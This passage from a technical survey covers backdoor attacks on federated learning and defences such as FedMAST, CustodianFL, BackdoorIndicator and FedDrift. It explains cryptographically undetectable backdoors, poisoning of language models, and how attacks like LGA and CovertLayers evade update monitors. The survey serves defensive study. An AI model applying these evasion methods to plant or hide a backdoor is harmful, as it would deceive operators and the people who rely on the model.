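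|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 4 |

This example makes the method look better than it is, because honest training also moves many weights steadily in one direction. The older version must also be clean. After clients have trained a model for thousands of rounds, the only trustworthy earlier version may be the initial model, which differs from the current one in almost every weight.

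The comparison is more useful against an insider or intruder who alters a stored model. The operator can keep a digital fingerprint of the model from the last round and check that the released file matches it exactly. This check requires no judgement about what training normally looks like, but it does not protect against a poisoned update submitted through the normal training process.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

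All these methods look for some trace that the attacker happened to leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in certain settings an attacker can avoid leaving any. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key, which lets it change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The paper has two main results, each of which depends on a cryptographic assumption.

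- **Undetectable from the answers.** Assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by giving the model inputs and observing its outputs.
- **Undetectable from the weights.** Assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Then for one particular training method, random Fourier features, there is a backdoor that no efficient test can detect even with the complete model and training data.

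"Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Almost all modern cryptography rests on assumptions of this sort, so looking for a loophole in them is unlikely to succeed.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that treats part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, and seeing some of them doesn't help anyone make new ones. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the extra component, but even then no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A search like Neural Cleanse would therefore fail on this backdoor in any practical amount of time.

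The second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to set up the model. A classifier with random Fourier features has the form

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right),$$

where training determines only the weights $w_i$, and the vectors $g_i$ and shifts $b_i$ are random. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden regularity that looks random to anyone without the key. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the sign of the sum and so the decision. The attacker can run the training itself exactly as agreed, on exactly the agreed data. However, the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work it out and use it.

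### Does the theorem cover a few malicious clients?

The theorem covers a dishonest operator, or a company that supplies the model from which federated training starts. Hospitals that receive such a model cannot rely on any test to show that it is clean. A malicious client has much less control, because it does not choose the architecture or the initial random numbers, and other clients' updates alter whatever it contributes.

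The backdoor in random Fourier features depends on the initial random numbers, so a client cannot plant it if the server draws them honestly. The signature backdoor needs an extra component, which a client cannot add but might be able to build from little-used parts of the existing network. To set the weights precisely in one round, the client would have to send an update large enough to outweigh everyone else's, and clipping prevents this.

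The component would also have to survive later training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer, so that further gradient descent does not change it. In a federated system this would expose the attacker, because every honest client would return an update of zero and the model would stop learning. To avoid this, an attacker would have to protect only the signature component, which the researchers say most natural versions of the construction already do. Whether a client could do all of this through averaged updates is an open question.

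They also thought that data poisoning would probably fail to produce an undetectable backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attacks in which the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers enters the training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. If the training succeeds in planting the backdoor, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the planted backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and reacts wrongly to at most 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong at most 5% of the time.

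Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when finding the secret meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This is encouraging for systems in which clients can corrupt only data, such as Google's 2026 design, where a published program computes the updates. The proof doesn't cover a client that constructs its update directly, or poisoned inputs tailored to a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has enough labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko expects these to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident. Collecting them is the main difficulty for an operator who doesn't yet suspect anything.

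### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, it may be possible to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a user can do this under certain conditions by adding random noise to many copies of an input, running the model on each copy and averaging the answers. In their example, a backdoor in a loan-approval model might react to the last few digits of the requested amount. If the bank averages the model's answers over many amounts within a few hundred dollars of the real one, hardly any of them contain the secret digits, and the backdoor loses its effect.

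The method works only if the trigger changes the input by less than the noise does, and if the correct answer doesn't normally depend on such small differences. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. The method doesn't work against a semantic backdoor, because a green car remains a green car when its picture is slightly blurred or grainy. The averaging also multiplies the computation needed for every answer, which is probably easier for a bank to handle than for a phone keyboard.

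Other methods change the model to remove backdoors. Wang and colleagues did this by deactivating the neurons that responded to the reconstructed trigger, or by training the model to ignore it, but both methods require finding a trigger first. Further training on trustworthy data, which Fenaux and colleagues combined with clipping, can be done without finding one. Ordinary safety training has failed to remove backdoors from language models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. This worked without knowledge of the trigger on the models tested.

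An operator can apply such a treatment to every version before release, whether or not anything looks suspicious. This avoids false alarms, but it reduces the accuracy of every release and requires extra computation. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because traces of a backdoor may remain in a model that appears clean. In a federated system, training resumes after the treatment, and the client that planted the backdoor may still be taking part.

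## Planted test tasks and checks on client updates: BackdoorIndicator and FedMAST

To exclude a client that plants backdoors, the operator has to examine each client's update. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, but all of them conflict with secure aggregation.

### A memory that a backdoor keeps alive

Li and Dai (2024), in *BackdoorIndicator*, make use of an interaction between two backdoors in the same model. A backdoor normally fades as honest clients go on training. If somebody later plants a second backdoor that leads to the same output, the first one lasts longer. The server can therefore plant a harmless one itself and see which clients preserve it:

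1. The server takes pictures unlike anything the model is supposed to classify and gives them labels from the model's own list. For a model that sorts cars and birds, these might be pictures of handwriting, some labelled "car" and some "bird".
2. It trains the global model on these pictures and sends it to the clients.
3. The clients train it on their own data and return it.
4. The server runs each returned model on the unusual pictures and calculates its accuracy separately for each label.
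5. If the accuracy for any label exceeds a set limit, the server flags the client as malicious and assumes that this label is the attacker's target.

An honest client has no pictures of handwriting, so its training on ordinary cars and birds gradually disturbs the model's answers for them. An attacker also trains on unusual pictures, such as cars with a coloured patch in the corner, labelled "bird". This strengthens whatever links unusual features to "bird", which also reinforces the model's answers for the handwriting that the server labelled "bird". The server doesn't need to know the trigger or the target.

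Li and Dai report that their method consistently outperformed the defences they compared it with, in a wide range of settings. *Coward* (2025) objects that neural networks tend to assign unfamiliar inputs to some arbitrary class with high confidence, which can make an honest client look guilty. Suppose the server uses 100 unusual pictures for each of ten labels and flags any accuracy above 80%:

| Returned model | Accuracy on pictures labelled "frog" | Accuracy on the others | Flagged? |
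|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, answers spread evenly over the classes | 10% | 10% | No |
| Honest, but calls 90% of all strange pictures frogs | 90% | about 1% | Yes |
| Malicious, with a backdoor that leads to "frog" | 90% | low | Yes |

The second model retains nothing of the planted task. The server could check whether a model also labels the other strange pictures as frogs, but a backdoor might have that effect, so the check would be inconclusive. *Coward* also plants something in the model, but its detector relies on collisions between backdoors.

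The method also depends on the attacker's inputs being unusual. Pictures of green cars are ordinary, so training on them may do little to preserve the server's planted task. An attacker who knows about the test could also presumably make the model forget that task by training it on unusual pictures with random labels.

### What FedMAST measures

FedMAST leaves the model alone and looks for traces in the updates. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), Subramanian, Khan and Islam argue that an attacker who suppresses one kind of evidence tends to produce another. An attacker can keep an update short, for example, but a backdoor that still works may then need most of the change to be in the last few layers. The server computes 22 structural features of every update, in five groups:

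| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Size and distance | Length of the update |
| Direction | Angle between the update and the average of the other clients' updates |
| Distribution over layers | Share of the change that falls on the final layer |
| Shape | Whether a few parameters changed far more than the rest |
| Agreement between layers | Whether the late layers changed in the same direction as in the average update |

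For each feature, FedMAST calculates how far the client is from the round's median, using the same median-based scale as Neural Cleanse. It combines these values into three scores. The round score is the average of the two most extreme features in the group where the client is most unusual. The pair score uses four pairs of features that an attacker would have trouble keeping normal at the same time, and combines the values in a pair as $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$. If an update is 2.5 units too far from the historical average and its late layers have changed by 2.5 units too much, the pair score is about 3.5. The history score compares the client with updates that the server accepted in earlier rounds.

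Six more features are spectral. The change to a layer is a table of numbers, and any such table is a sum of simple patterns whose strengths are called singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, from strongest to weakest. FedMAST measures how much the strongest pattern dominates and how evenly the strengths are spread:

$$R = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j \quad \text{with } p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k}.$$

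Strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give $R = 0.4$ and $H = 1.28$, while strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give $R = 0.7$ and $H = 0.94$. FedMAST computes both figures for three stages of the network, standardises them, and subtracts the average $R$ from the average $H$. The result $s$ is positive if the client's change is spread more evenly than other clients'.

One such value proves little, so the server keeps a running average for each client:

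$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,D_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,s .$$

Suppose an honest client's $s$ varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, while an attacker's averages 0.8. In a single round, 0.8 is well within the normal range for an honest client. Over many rounds, the standard deviation of $D$ falls to about 0.42 while the attacker's average stays at 0.8, almost two standard deviations above zero.

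### From scores to a decision

The server then decides which updates to use:

1. It marks a client for rejection if at least two of the three structural scores are far above the round's median.
2. It also marks a client whose running spectral average is too high, once that client has taken part five times.
3. It tries to divide the clients into two clusters. If one is at least 1.5 times as far from the accepted history as the other, the server keeps the nearer cluster and removes the worst suspects from it. Otherwise it removes all marked clients. If fewer than five remain, it takes back the least suspicious, but never a client with a spectral mark.
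4. It compares the accepted updates with the rejected ones. If the accepted ones are much further from the history, it has probably kept the wrong clients, and it selects again.
5. If the round looks reliable, it averages the accepted updates and adds the most ordinary ones to the history. Otherwise it takes the median of each parameter and leaves the history unchanged.

The last step avoids a weakness of BaFFLe, where every accepted model became part of the standard for the next.

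The limit in the second step is the 85th percentile of the clients' spectral averages, or 0.5 if that is higher. Up to 15% of clients with enough history therefore exceed it even when nobody is attacking.

### FedMAST's results by attack

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST by training a small network of about 270,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 photographs for 200 rounds. The photographs were divided among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. Once an attack began, malicious clients took part in every round.

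| Attack and how it hides | Malicious clients per round | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Backdoor success rate, last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale: stays close to honest updates | 1 | 96.5% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| Neurotoxin: uses parameters that honest training hardly changes | 1 | 100% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| BC-Layers: changes the layers most important to the backdoor | 1 | 100% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
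| LGA: imitates the honest direction in each layer | 3 | 92.3% | 23.8% | 1.6% |
| DBA: splits the trigger among four clients | 4 | 100% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| 3DFed: coordinates clients and sends decoys | 3 | 100% | 9.8% | 1.2% |

A clean model produces a success rate of roughly 1% by mistake. Main-task accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%. The checks added 2.7 seconds per round, or 9% of the running time.

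Against LGA, FedMAST depends almost entirely on its spectral check, despite having 28 features. 89% of LGA's updates exceeded the spectral limit, while less than 2% exceeded each of the three structural limits. In component tests, switching off the spectral check reduced detection of LGA from 99.7% to 29.6% and raised the backdoor's success rate from 1.2% to 24.1%. 3DFed's updates, by contrast, all exceeded the three structural limits and never exceeded the spectral one.

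More attackers also weaken it. The backdoor's success rate stayed near 1% with one or two LGA clients among the ten, but reached 3.1% with three and 8.2% with five. In the last round of the test with five, it was 14.3%.

The low success rates come partly from the median, which FedMAST uses instead of the average in rounds it treats as suspicious. It treated 98% of rounds as suspicious during the LGA attack and every round during DBA. Using the median reduced accuracy on photographs only slightly, but it made the word model in the Cornell experiments noticeably less accurate, and the FedMAST tests include no language model.

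The researchers also built CovertLayers, an attack designed to evade FedMAST. It changes the layers that the backdoor needs, blends the update with an estimate of what honest clients would send, and adds noise to the other layers so that the change looks less concentrated. FedMAST rejected every CovertLayers update and kept the attack's success rate at about 1%, compared with almost 100% under plain averaging.

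This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of CovertLayers' updates exceeded all three structural limits, even though the attack was designed to suppress that kind of evidence. LGA, which was not designed against FedMAST, almost never exceeded the same limits. A harder test would combine LGA's concealment with an attempt to keep the spectral average low. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks on the spectral record to future work.

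### Honest clients that FedMAST rejects

In the LGA run, the server rejected 501 malicious updates and 346 honest ones. Three of the ten clients were malicious in most rounds. If attackers were as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues expect, almost every rejected update would come from an honest client.

Subramanian and colleagues also made the clients' data more uneven. They divided it using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, where a smaller $\alpha$ makes the mix of classes differ more between clients. All the figures below are for LGA.

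| $\alpha$ | Honest updates rejected | Backdoor success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23.8% | 1.6% | 95.8% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 24.4–29.4% | 1.7–2.2% | 95.6–95.9% |

The uneven data hardly helped the backdoor, but it caused the server to reject honest clients, and a few of them accounted for most of the rejections. In each run with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the server rejected the five worst-affected honest clients 82% to 93% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.3$, their mix of labels was about as varied as everyone else's, so an operator could not have predicted from the labels which clients would be most affected.

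Accuracy on the standard test set does not reveal this problem, because other clients supply similar pictures. If the server rejects nine out of ten updates from a hospital, the hospital may end up with a model that has learned almost nothing from its patients. The researchers suggest calibrating the limits for each client.

FedMAST also has to recognise returning clients. A client can use a pseudonym but has to keep the same one, and the spectral check needs it to appear five times. Hospitals and banks meet these conditions easily, but most phones don't. Under Google's new system, a device could take part in at most three rounds of training the English keyboard model, so the spectral check, which caught LGA, would never start. An attacker might also escape by registering again under a new name, but the researchers did not test this.

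FedMAST also needs a trustworthy history. The main experiments started with records from 50 rounds known to be free of attacks. Without such records, FedMAST collects its own during two warm-up rounds. When one client attacked from the first round, the backdoor's success rate was about 20% in those two rounds, and the server then rejected all 98 of the attacker's remaining updates.

### The same defence in different tests

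These figures come from FedMAST's designers, who also chose the attacks and the competing defences. One of the competitors, FLAME, did well in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, which also used CIFAR-10. The results differ enormously:

| Test of FLAME on CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 2025 benchmark, average of seven attacks | 17.9% |
| FedMAST study, CovertLayers | 26.2% |
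| FedMAST study, 3DFed | 85.3% |
| FedMAST study, DBA | 89.5% |
| FedMAST study, LGA | 94.7% |

Against LGA, FLAME rejected only half of the malicious updates, along with 26% of the honest ones. AlignIns, a 2025 method that checks the direction of updates, did worse than chance, rejecting 65% of honest updates and only 46% of malicious ones.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they tested different attacks and the proportion of malicious clients sometimes differed. FLAME failed in FedMAST tests with three or four malicious clients among ten, while some of the benchmark's tests had four among 20. Dao and colleagues also found that a seemingly minor choice, whether malicious clients share a dataset, affects the results. A published detection rate therefore describes how a detector performed against a particular attack in a particular set-up. FedMAST's rates call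 for the same caution until other researchers have tried to defeat it.

### CustodianFL and the three-sigma rule

FedMAST runs all its checks in every round, which burdens honest clients even when nobody attacks. *Kick Bad Guys Out! Conditionally Activated Anomaly Detection in Federated Learning* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CustodianFL, which tries to avoid this by dividing the work into two stages.

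The first stage runs every round. The server compares each client's model with the last global model and with the model it last accepted from that client, using only the second-to-last layer to save time. It measures the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of parameters point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If every similarity is above a limit, usually 0.5, the server averages all the models as normal.

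If any similarity falls below the limit, the second stage starts. The server calculates each model's distance from the last global model, then the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances. It removes every client whose distance exceeds $\mu + \lambda\sigma$. With $\lambda = 3$ this is the three-sigma rule. If the distances follow a normal distribution, an honest client's distance exceeds $\mu + 3\sigma$ only about once in 740 times.

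With ten clients, however, the rule can never remove anyone, just as it could never have flagged one of the ten classes in the Neural Cleanse example. Suppose nine honest clients have distances of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, and the tenth client is an attacker:

| Attacker's distance | Mean | Standard deviation | Three-sigma limit | Attacker's position above the mean | Same position, measured with medians |
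|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 3.4 | 21.1 | 2.67 σ | 6.7 |
| 50 | 14 | 12.7 | 52.1 | 2.83 σ | 27 |
| 1,000 | 109 | 313 | 1,048 | 2.85 σ | 668 |

The attacker's own distance raises the limit, which always stays just out of reach. If the nine honest clients are equal and the attacker exceeds them by $d$, the mean rises by $0.1d$ and the attacker lies $0.9d$ above it. The standard deviation is

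$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(0.9d)^2 + 9\,(0.1d)^2}{9}} = 0.316\,d,$$

and $0.9d / 0.316d = 2.85$, however large $d$ is. At least 11 clients are necessary before a single outlier can exceed three standard deviations. The median-based scale that FedMAST uses doesn't have this problem.

Several attackers hide one another even better. If four of the ten clients send equally distant models, none of them can be more than 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Han and colleagues tested various values of $\lambda$ with four malicious clients out of ten. They got the best results with 0.5, probably for this reason, and used that value in most of their experiments. For backdoor attacks by one client in ten, they used 2.

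A limit of half a standard deviation is very strict when all clients are honest. Under a normal distribution, 31% of them exceed it, and the second stage would remove them each time it ran. Han and colleagues prove an upper bound on this error, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ the bound is 70%, which does not guarantee a low error rate. CustodianFL therefore relies on the first stage to prevent unnecessary removals. In their tests, the first stage judged correctly whether there was an attack in at least 93% of rounds. If it gave a false alarm in 7% of clean rounds, the server would lose about 2% of honest updates overall instead of 31%.

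The first stage detects crude attacks much more easily than careful ones. It compares the layer's parameters, not the changes to them, and every client starts the round with the same parameters. If a client changes the layer at right angles to its existing parameters, the change must be 1.7 times as long as the layer's parameter vector to lower the similarity to 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Random parameters differ that much, and so can a greatly enlarged update that replaces the global model in one round. An LGA client, which imitates honest updates, would most likely pass, and the second stage would never start.

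Han and colleagues judged the defence against backdoors by test accuracy, which stayed close to that of an unattacked model. The Cornell models also kept their accuracy, even though the backdoor worked almost perfectly.

### Checking updates that the server may not see

BackdoorIndicator, FedMAST and CustodianFL require the server to have access to each client's update or model. CustodianFL and FedMAST also keep records of clients between rounds, whereas Google's 2019 system deliberately stored no individual updates. An operator that promises secure aggregation could keep some of these checks in three ways.

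FedMAST's checks could run inside a trusted execution environment, in an approved program like the one in Google's new system. They took 2.7 seconds per round on ordinary hardware for a very small network, which suggests that the calculation itself is fast enough to be practical, though protected hardware and larger models would add to the time. Publishing the program would not necessarily make the checks useless. Subramanian and colleagues assume that the attacker may know the method but not the current limits or the clients' records, which the environment could keep hidden.

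**On sums of small groups.** The server could apply secure aggregation to several groups and compare their sums. This needs no new cryptography, but each group hides its members' peculiarities, including an attacker's. If honest updates vary randomly on some measure with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of $m$ updates varies by $\sqrt{m}$. An attacker who would stand out by 8 standard deviations alone then stands out by $8/\sqrt{m}$:

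| Clients in the group | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's signal, in standard deviations | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The signal disappears in groups of a few hundred phones, as in Google's 2019 system. Dividing ten hospitals into groups of four would leave only two or three sums to compare. The server could reshuffle the groups every round and look for a client that repeatedly appears in suspicious groups, but this would also gradually reveal information about honest clients.

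A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. CustodianFL uses such proofs to protect clients from a dishonest server, which must prove that it ran both stages as agreed. The server still sees every model.

Almost all the measured computing time goes into producing the proof. On a 16-core machine, a proof took 33 seconds for a small image network and 100 seconds for a larger one, while a client could check it in 3 milliseconds. These times cover only the second-to-last layer, which in the small network has 7,936 of 1.2 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion, a proof for the whole network would take about 83 minutes per round. This matters because the version of CustodianFL that Han and colleagues designed to resist adaptive attackers uses the whole model. In an earlier version of the paper, Han, Buyukates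 and colleagues (2023) named slow proof generation as an obstacle to wider use.

To preserve secure aggregation, the clients would have to produce the proofs. A client can prove properties of its own update, such as that its length is below a limit or that the resulting model is similar enough to the last global one, but it cannot prove that it would pass FedMAST's checks, because those depend on what the other clients sent in the same round.

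Proving CustodianFL's first stage took 12 seconds for ten clients, or 1.2 seconds per client for 7,936 parameters. At the same rate, a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters would take roughly three and a half minutes per client on that 16-core machine, and longer on a phone. The operator would then know that each hidden update respected the limit, but an update trained entirely on poisoned sentences can also respect it.

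## Alerts on drift: FedDrift and the arithmetic of false alarms

A hospital whose updates suddenly look unusual may have bought a new scanner. A check like FedMAST may then reject its updates just when the model needs to learn from them. Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, instead assumed that a client whose data changes needs a model that suits the new data. In their method, FedDrift, each client raises an alarm when the model's errors on that client's data increase.

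### When clients change at different times

Concept drift is a change in the distribution of a client's data. In an example from Jothimurugesan and colleagues, keyboard users begin to type "war" after "Ukraine" when they hear news of the war, some sooner than others. Until everyone has heard, no single model suits all users.

A worldwide average can hide such a change. The researchers took satellite pictures from 2002 to 2017 and had a model sort them by building type or land use. Around 2014 the mix of buildings changed considerably in the African pictures but only slowly worldwide. After that, a model trained on all regions classified only 48% of the African pictures correctly, and 66% of the rest.

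FedDrift therefore keeps several global models, each for a group of clients with similar data. At every time step, which may contain many rounds of training, it works as follows:

1. Each client tests all the current models on its newly arrived data and notes the lowest loss.
2. The client raises an alarm if this loss is higher than the lowest loss at the previous step by more than a threshold $\delta$.
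3. A client without an alarm joins the group whose model did best on its data. A client with an alarm starts a new model of its own.
4. The server merges groups whose models work about equally well on each other's data.
5. Each group trains its model by federated averaging.

If $\ell_{c,m}^{(t)}$ is the loss of model $m$ on client $c$'s new data at time $t$, the rule in the second step is

$$\min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(t)} > \min_m \ell_{c,m}^{(t-1)} + \delta .$$

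Suppose $\delta$ is 0.10 and there are two models, whose losses at one client were 0.30 and 0.90. If the losses are now 0.95 and 0.33, the first model no longer suits the client, but the second does. The lowest loss has risen by only 0.03, so the client changes groups without an alarm. If the losses are now 0.95 and 0.90, neither model suits the new data, and the client starts a new one.

For the fourth step, let $L_{ij}$ be the loss of group $i$'s model on group $j$'s data. The distance between the groups is

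$$D(i,j) = \max(L_{ij} - L_{ii},\; L_{ji} - L_{jj},\; 0),$$

and the server merges them if it is below $\delta$. This also corrects some false alarms, because a client that started a new model without good reason soon rejoins the others.

### What regrouping gained

In the artificial tests, ten clients each received 500 new examples at each of ten time steps. In one test the clients classified handwritten digits, and drift swapped the labels of two digits, such as 1 and 2. In the satellite test, the five clients were regions of the world and most time steps were single years. The table gives average accuracy.

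| Test | Plain averaging | Best competing method | FedDrift | Correct groups known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points above or below a curve, labels reversed | 52.1% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Digits, two labellings | 87.4% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Digits, four labellings | 83.0% | 83.0% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Satellite pictures | 58.6% | 59.4% | 64.8% | not known |

FedDrift helped most when several changes occurred at once. In the satellite test, it moved Africa to a model that had started in Oceania in 2014, then gave Africa a separate model in 2016. No one had planted this drift, so the gain of more than five points over the best competing method is the strongest evidence that FedDrift works outside artificial tests.

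For the artificial tests, these averages leave out the time steps at which drift occurred, because no method can adapt before it has seen the new data. With those steps included, FedDrift's lead over plain averaging on the digits with four labellings falls from 11 points to 4. In another test, where drift introduced new digits without relabelling the old ones, FedDrift averaged 70.7% over all time steps, while a single model with an adjustable learning rate reached 89.4%. A single model can learn all the digits, so when a client first encounters digits that other clients have already seen, the model can already classify them. Separate models are worthwhile mainly when the same input needs different answers at different clients.

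Lowering the threshold $\delta$ speeds up detection but causes more false alarms, a compromise that *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes for drift detectors in general. Jothimurugesan and colleagues tried ten thresholds on each dataset and reported results for the best one, which an operator could not know beforehand. A fixed threshold of 0.04 changed the results by at most one percentage point, though they checked this in only one trial. With a threshold of 0.01, three clients raised false alarms at one step of the test with reversed labels. These false alarms created unnecessary models, which FedDrift merged with the original within two steps.

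FedDrift isn't designed to detect attacks. A backdoor with a rare trigger hardly changes the loss on a client's ordinary data, so it raises no alarm. Jothimurugesan and colleagues assume the system should adapt to every observed drift, and leave excluding anomalies to later work. They also warn that the method sends a model trained by one client to all the others, which could reveal that client's data. FedDrift needs clients that take part in every round and store their earlier results, so it suits hospitals much better than phones.

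It can also miss slow changes, like any alarm that compares each step only with the one before. *Shift Happens* (2025) describes gradual drift as harder to detect than sudden shifts because it often requires sustained monitoring.

### Newer detectors

More recent methods are designed to identify the kind of change that has occurred. *FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025) distinguishes changes in the correct answers from changes in the inputs or the mix of classes. If the correct answers have changed, a client's old data is misleading, and the client should train only on new data. If hospitals merely see more flu patients in winter, the old data is still useful.

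To tell these apart, each client calculates the model's average output for each class and sends these averages to the server, which groups similar clients. If a client's old and new averages fall into different groups, the method treats this as a change in the correct answers. Peng and Tang report average accuracy gains of 7.8 to 8.5% over competing methods on three image collections. But a new scanner can also change the average output for a class without changing any diagnosis, so the distinction may be less clear in practice. The server also needs each client's individual averages, which secure aggregation would hide.

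Clients often lack correct answers for their newest data, so *Fed-ADE* (2026) instead measures changes in the model's uncertainty and in its internal representation of the inputs. The more these change, the faster the client adapts its model. *FedDAG* (2026) looks at the mix of classes on each client and flags a client when roughly 20% of its data has changed. The flagged client then trains alone for some rounds before the server decides whether it belongs in a different group.

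In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026), the server combines the clients' models only after a detector has confirmed drift. This saves communication, but if the detector misses drift, the model stays out of date.

Other researchers treat a similar signal as evidence of an attack. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) reduces a client's influence for several rounds if its reported loss changes abnormally. In the experiment, a malicious client was detected because it reported manipulated losses, which produced sudden spikes. The method would presumably miss an attacker who reported normal losses. It might also reduce the influence of a hospital with a new scanner, whereas FedDrift would give that hospital its own model.

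*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) uses "client drift" to mean deliberate attacks, labelling errors or changes in the data, and looks for all three in the weights that clients send. An alarm of this kind shows that a client has changed, but the operator still has to find out why.

### Has the data changed, or the model?

A comparison of four scores helps to answer this. The operator tests an earlier version of the model and the current one, both on older data and on recent data. Two cases might look like this:

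| Accuracy | Case 1: old data | Case 1: new data | Case 2: old data | Case 2: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92 | 85 | 92 | 91 |
| New model | 92 | 86 | 84 | 83 |

In the first case, both models do much worse on the new data, so the data has changed. In the second, the new model does worse on both sets, including the old data that the old model handled well, so the model has changed. An operator who knew only the usual figures, the old model on old data and the new model on new data, would have seen falls from 92 to 86 and from 92 to 83, and could not have told that the causes were different.

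The operator can also calculate how much each cause contributes. Write $A_{mn}$ for the accuracy of model $m$ on data $n$, with $o$ for old and $n$ for new. Then

$$\text{data effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{on} - A_{oo}) + (A_{nn} - A_{no})\big],$$

$$\text{model effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{no} - A_{oo}) + (A_{nn} - A_{on})\big].$$

The two effects add up to the total change. In the first case they are −6.5 and +0.5 points, and in the second −1 and −8.

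All four scores still need checking, because the effects can be near zero even when the new model has become worse on the old data. Suppose the old model scores 92 on the old data and 85 on the new, while the new model scores 84 and 91. The effects are 0 and −1, but the new model has adapted to the new data and lost eight points on the old. That loss is acceptable only if the old kind of input won't return, as it might every winter. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, warn that a server that cannot see the clients' data may be unable to tell useful adaptation from forgetting.

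In a federated system, each client can test both models on its old and recent examples, then report four counts of correct answers and the sizes of the two sets. Secure aggregation can add up these six numbers, so the server learns only the totals. The same clients should produce all four scores, because otherwise a difference may only reflect which clients were available, as with the daily cycle in Gboard's loss. Clients that delete old data can't take part, but if the server has a fixed probe set, it can use that as the old data.

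A model can change without being attacked. Its accuracy may fall because an engineer set the learning rate too high, a software update introduced a bug, or the last rounds happened to include many clients with unusual data. Noise added to protect privacy can also be responsible. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, Hoang (2025) trained models to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans while each client added noise to what it sent. With the stricter privacy settings, one client's training loss rose over the 100 rounds even though there was no attack.

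Four normal scores do not prove that there has been no attack, since a backdoor with a rare trigger may leave them all unchanged. An attacker could also produce the pattern in the first case by relabeling the recent data on many clients. Both models would then appear to do badly on that data, and the operator would mistake the attack for real drift.

### Adding up small changes

A gradual decline may never produce a single alarming reading. Industrial quality control, where according to *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection* (2018) the study of such problems began, has long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect small but persistent changes. It adds up the excess over a fixed allowance:

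$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } C_t > h .$$

Here $z_t$ is the reading from round $t$, such as the error rate on a probe set, expressed in standard deviations above its normal level. The sum starts at zero. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and $h$ is the alarm limit. Take an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
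|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading $z_t$ | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Reading minus allowance | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sum $C_t$ | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

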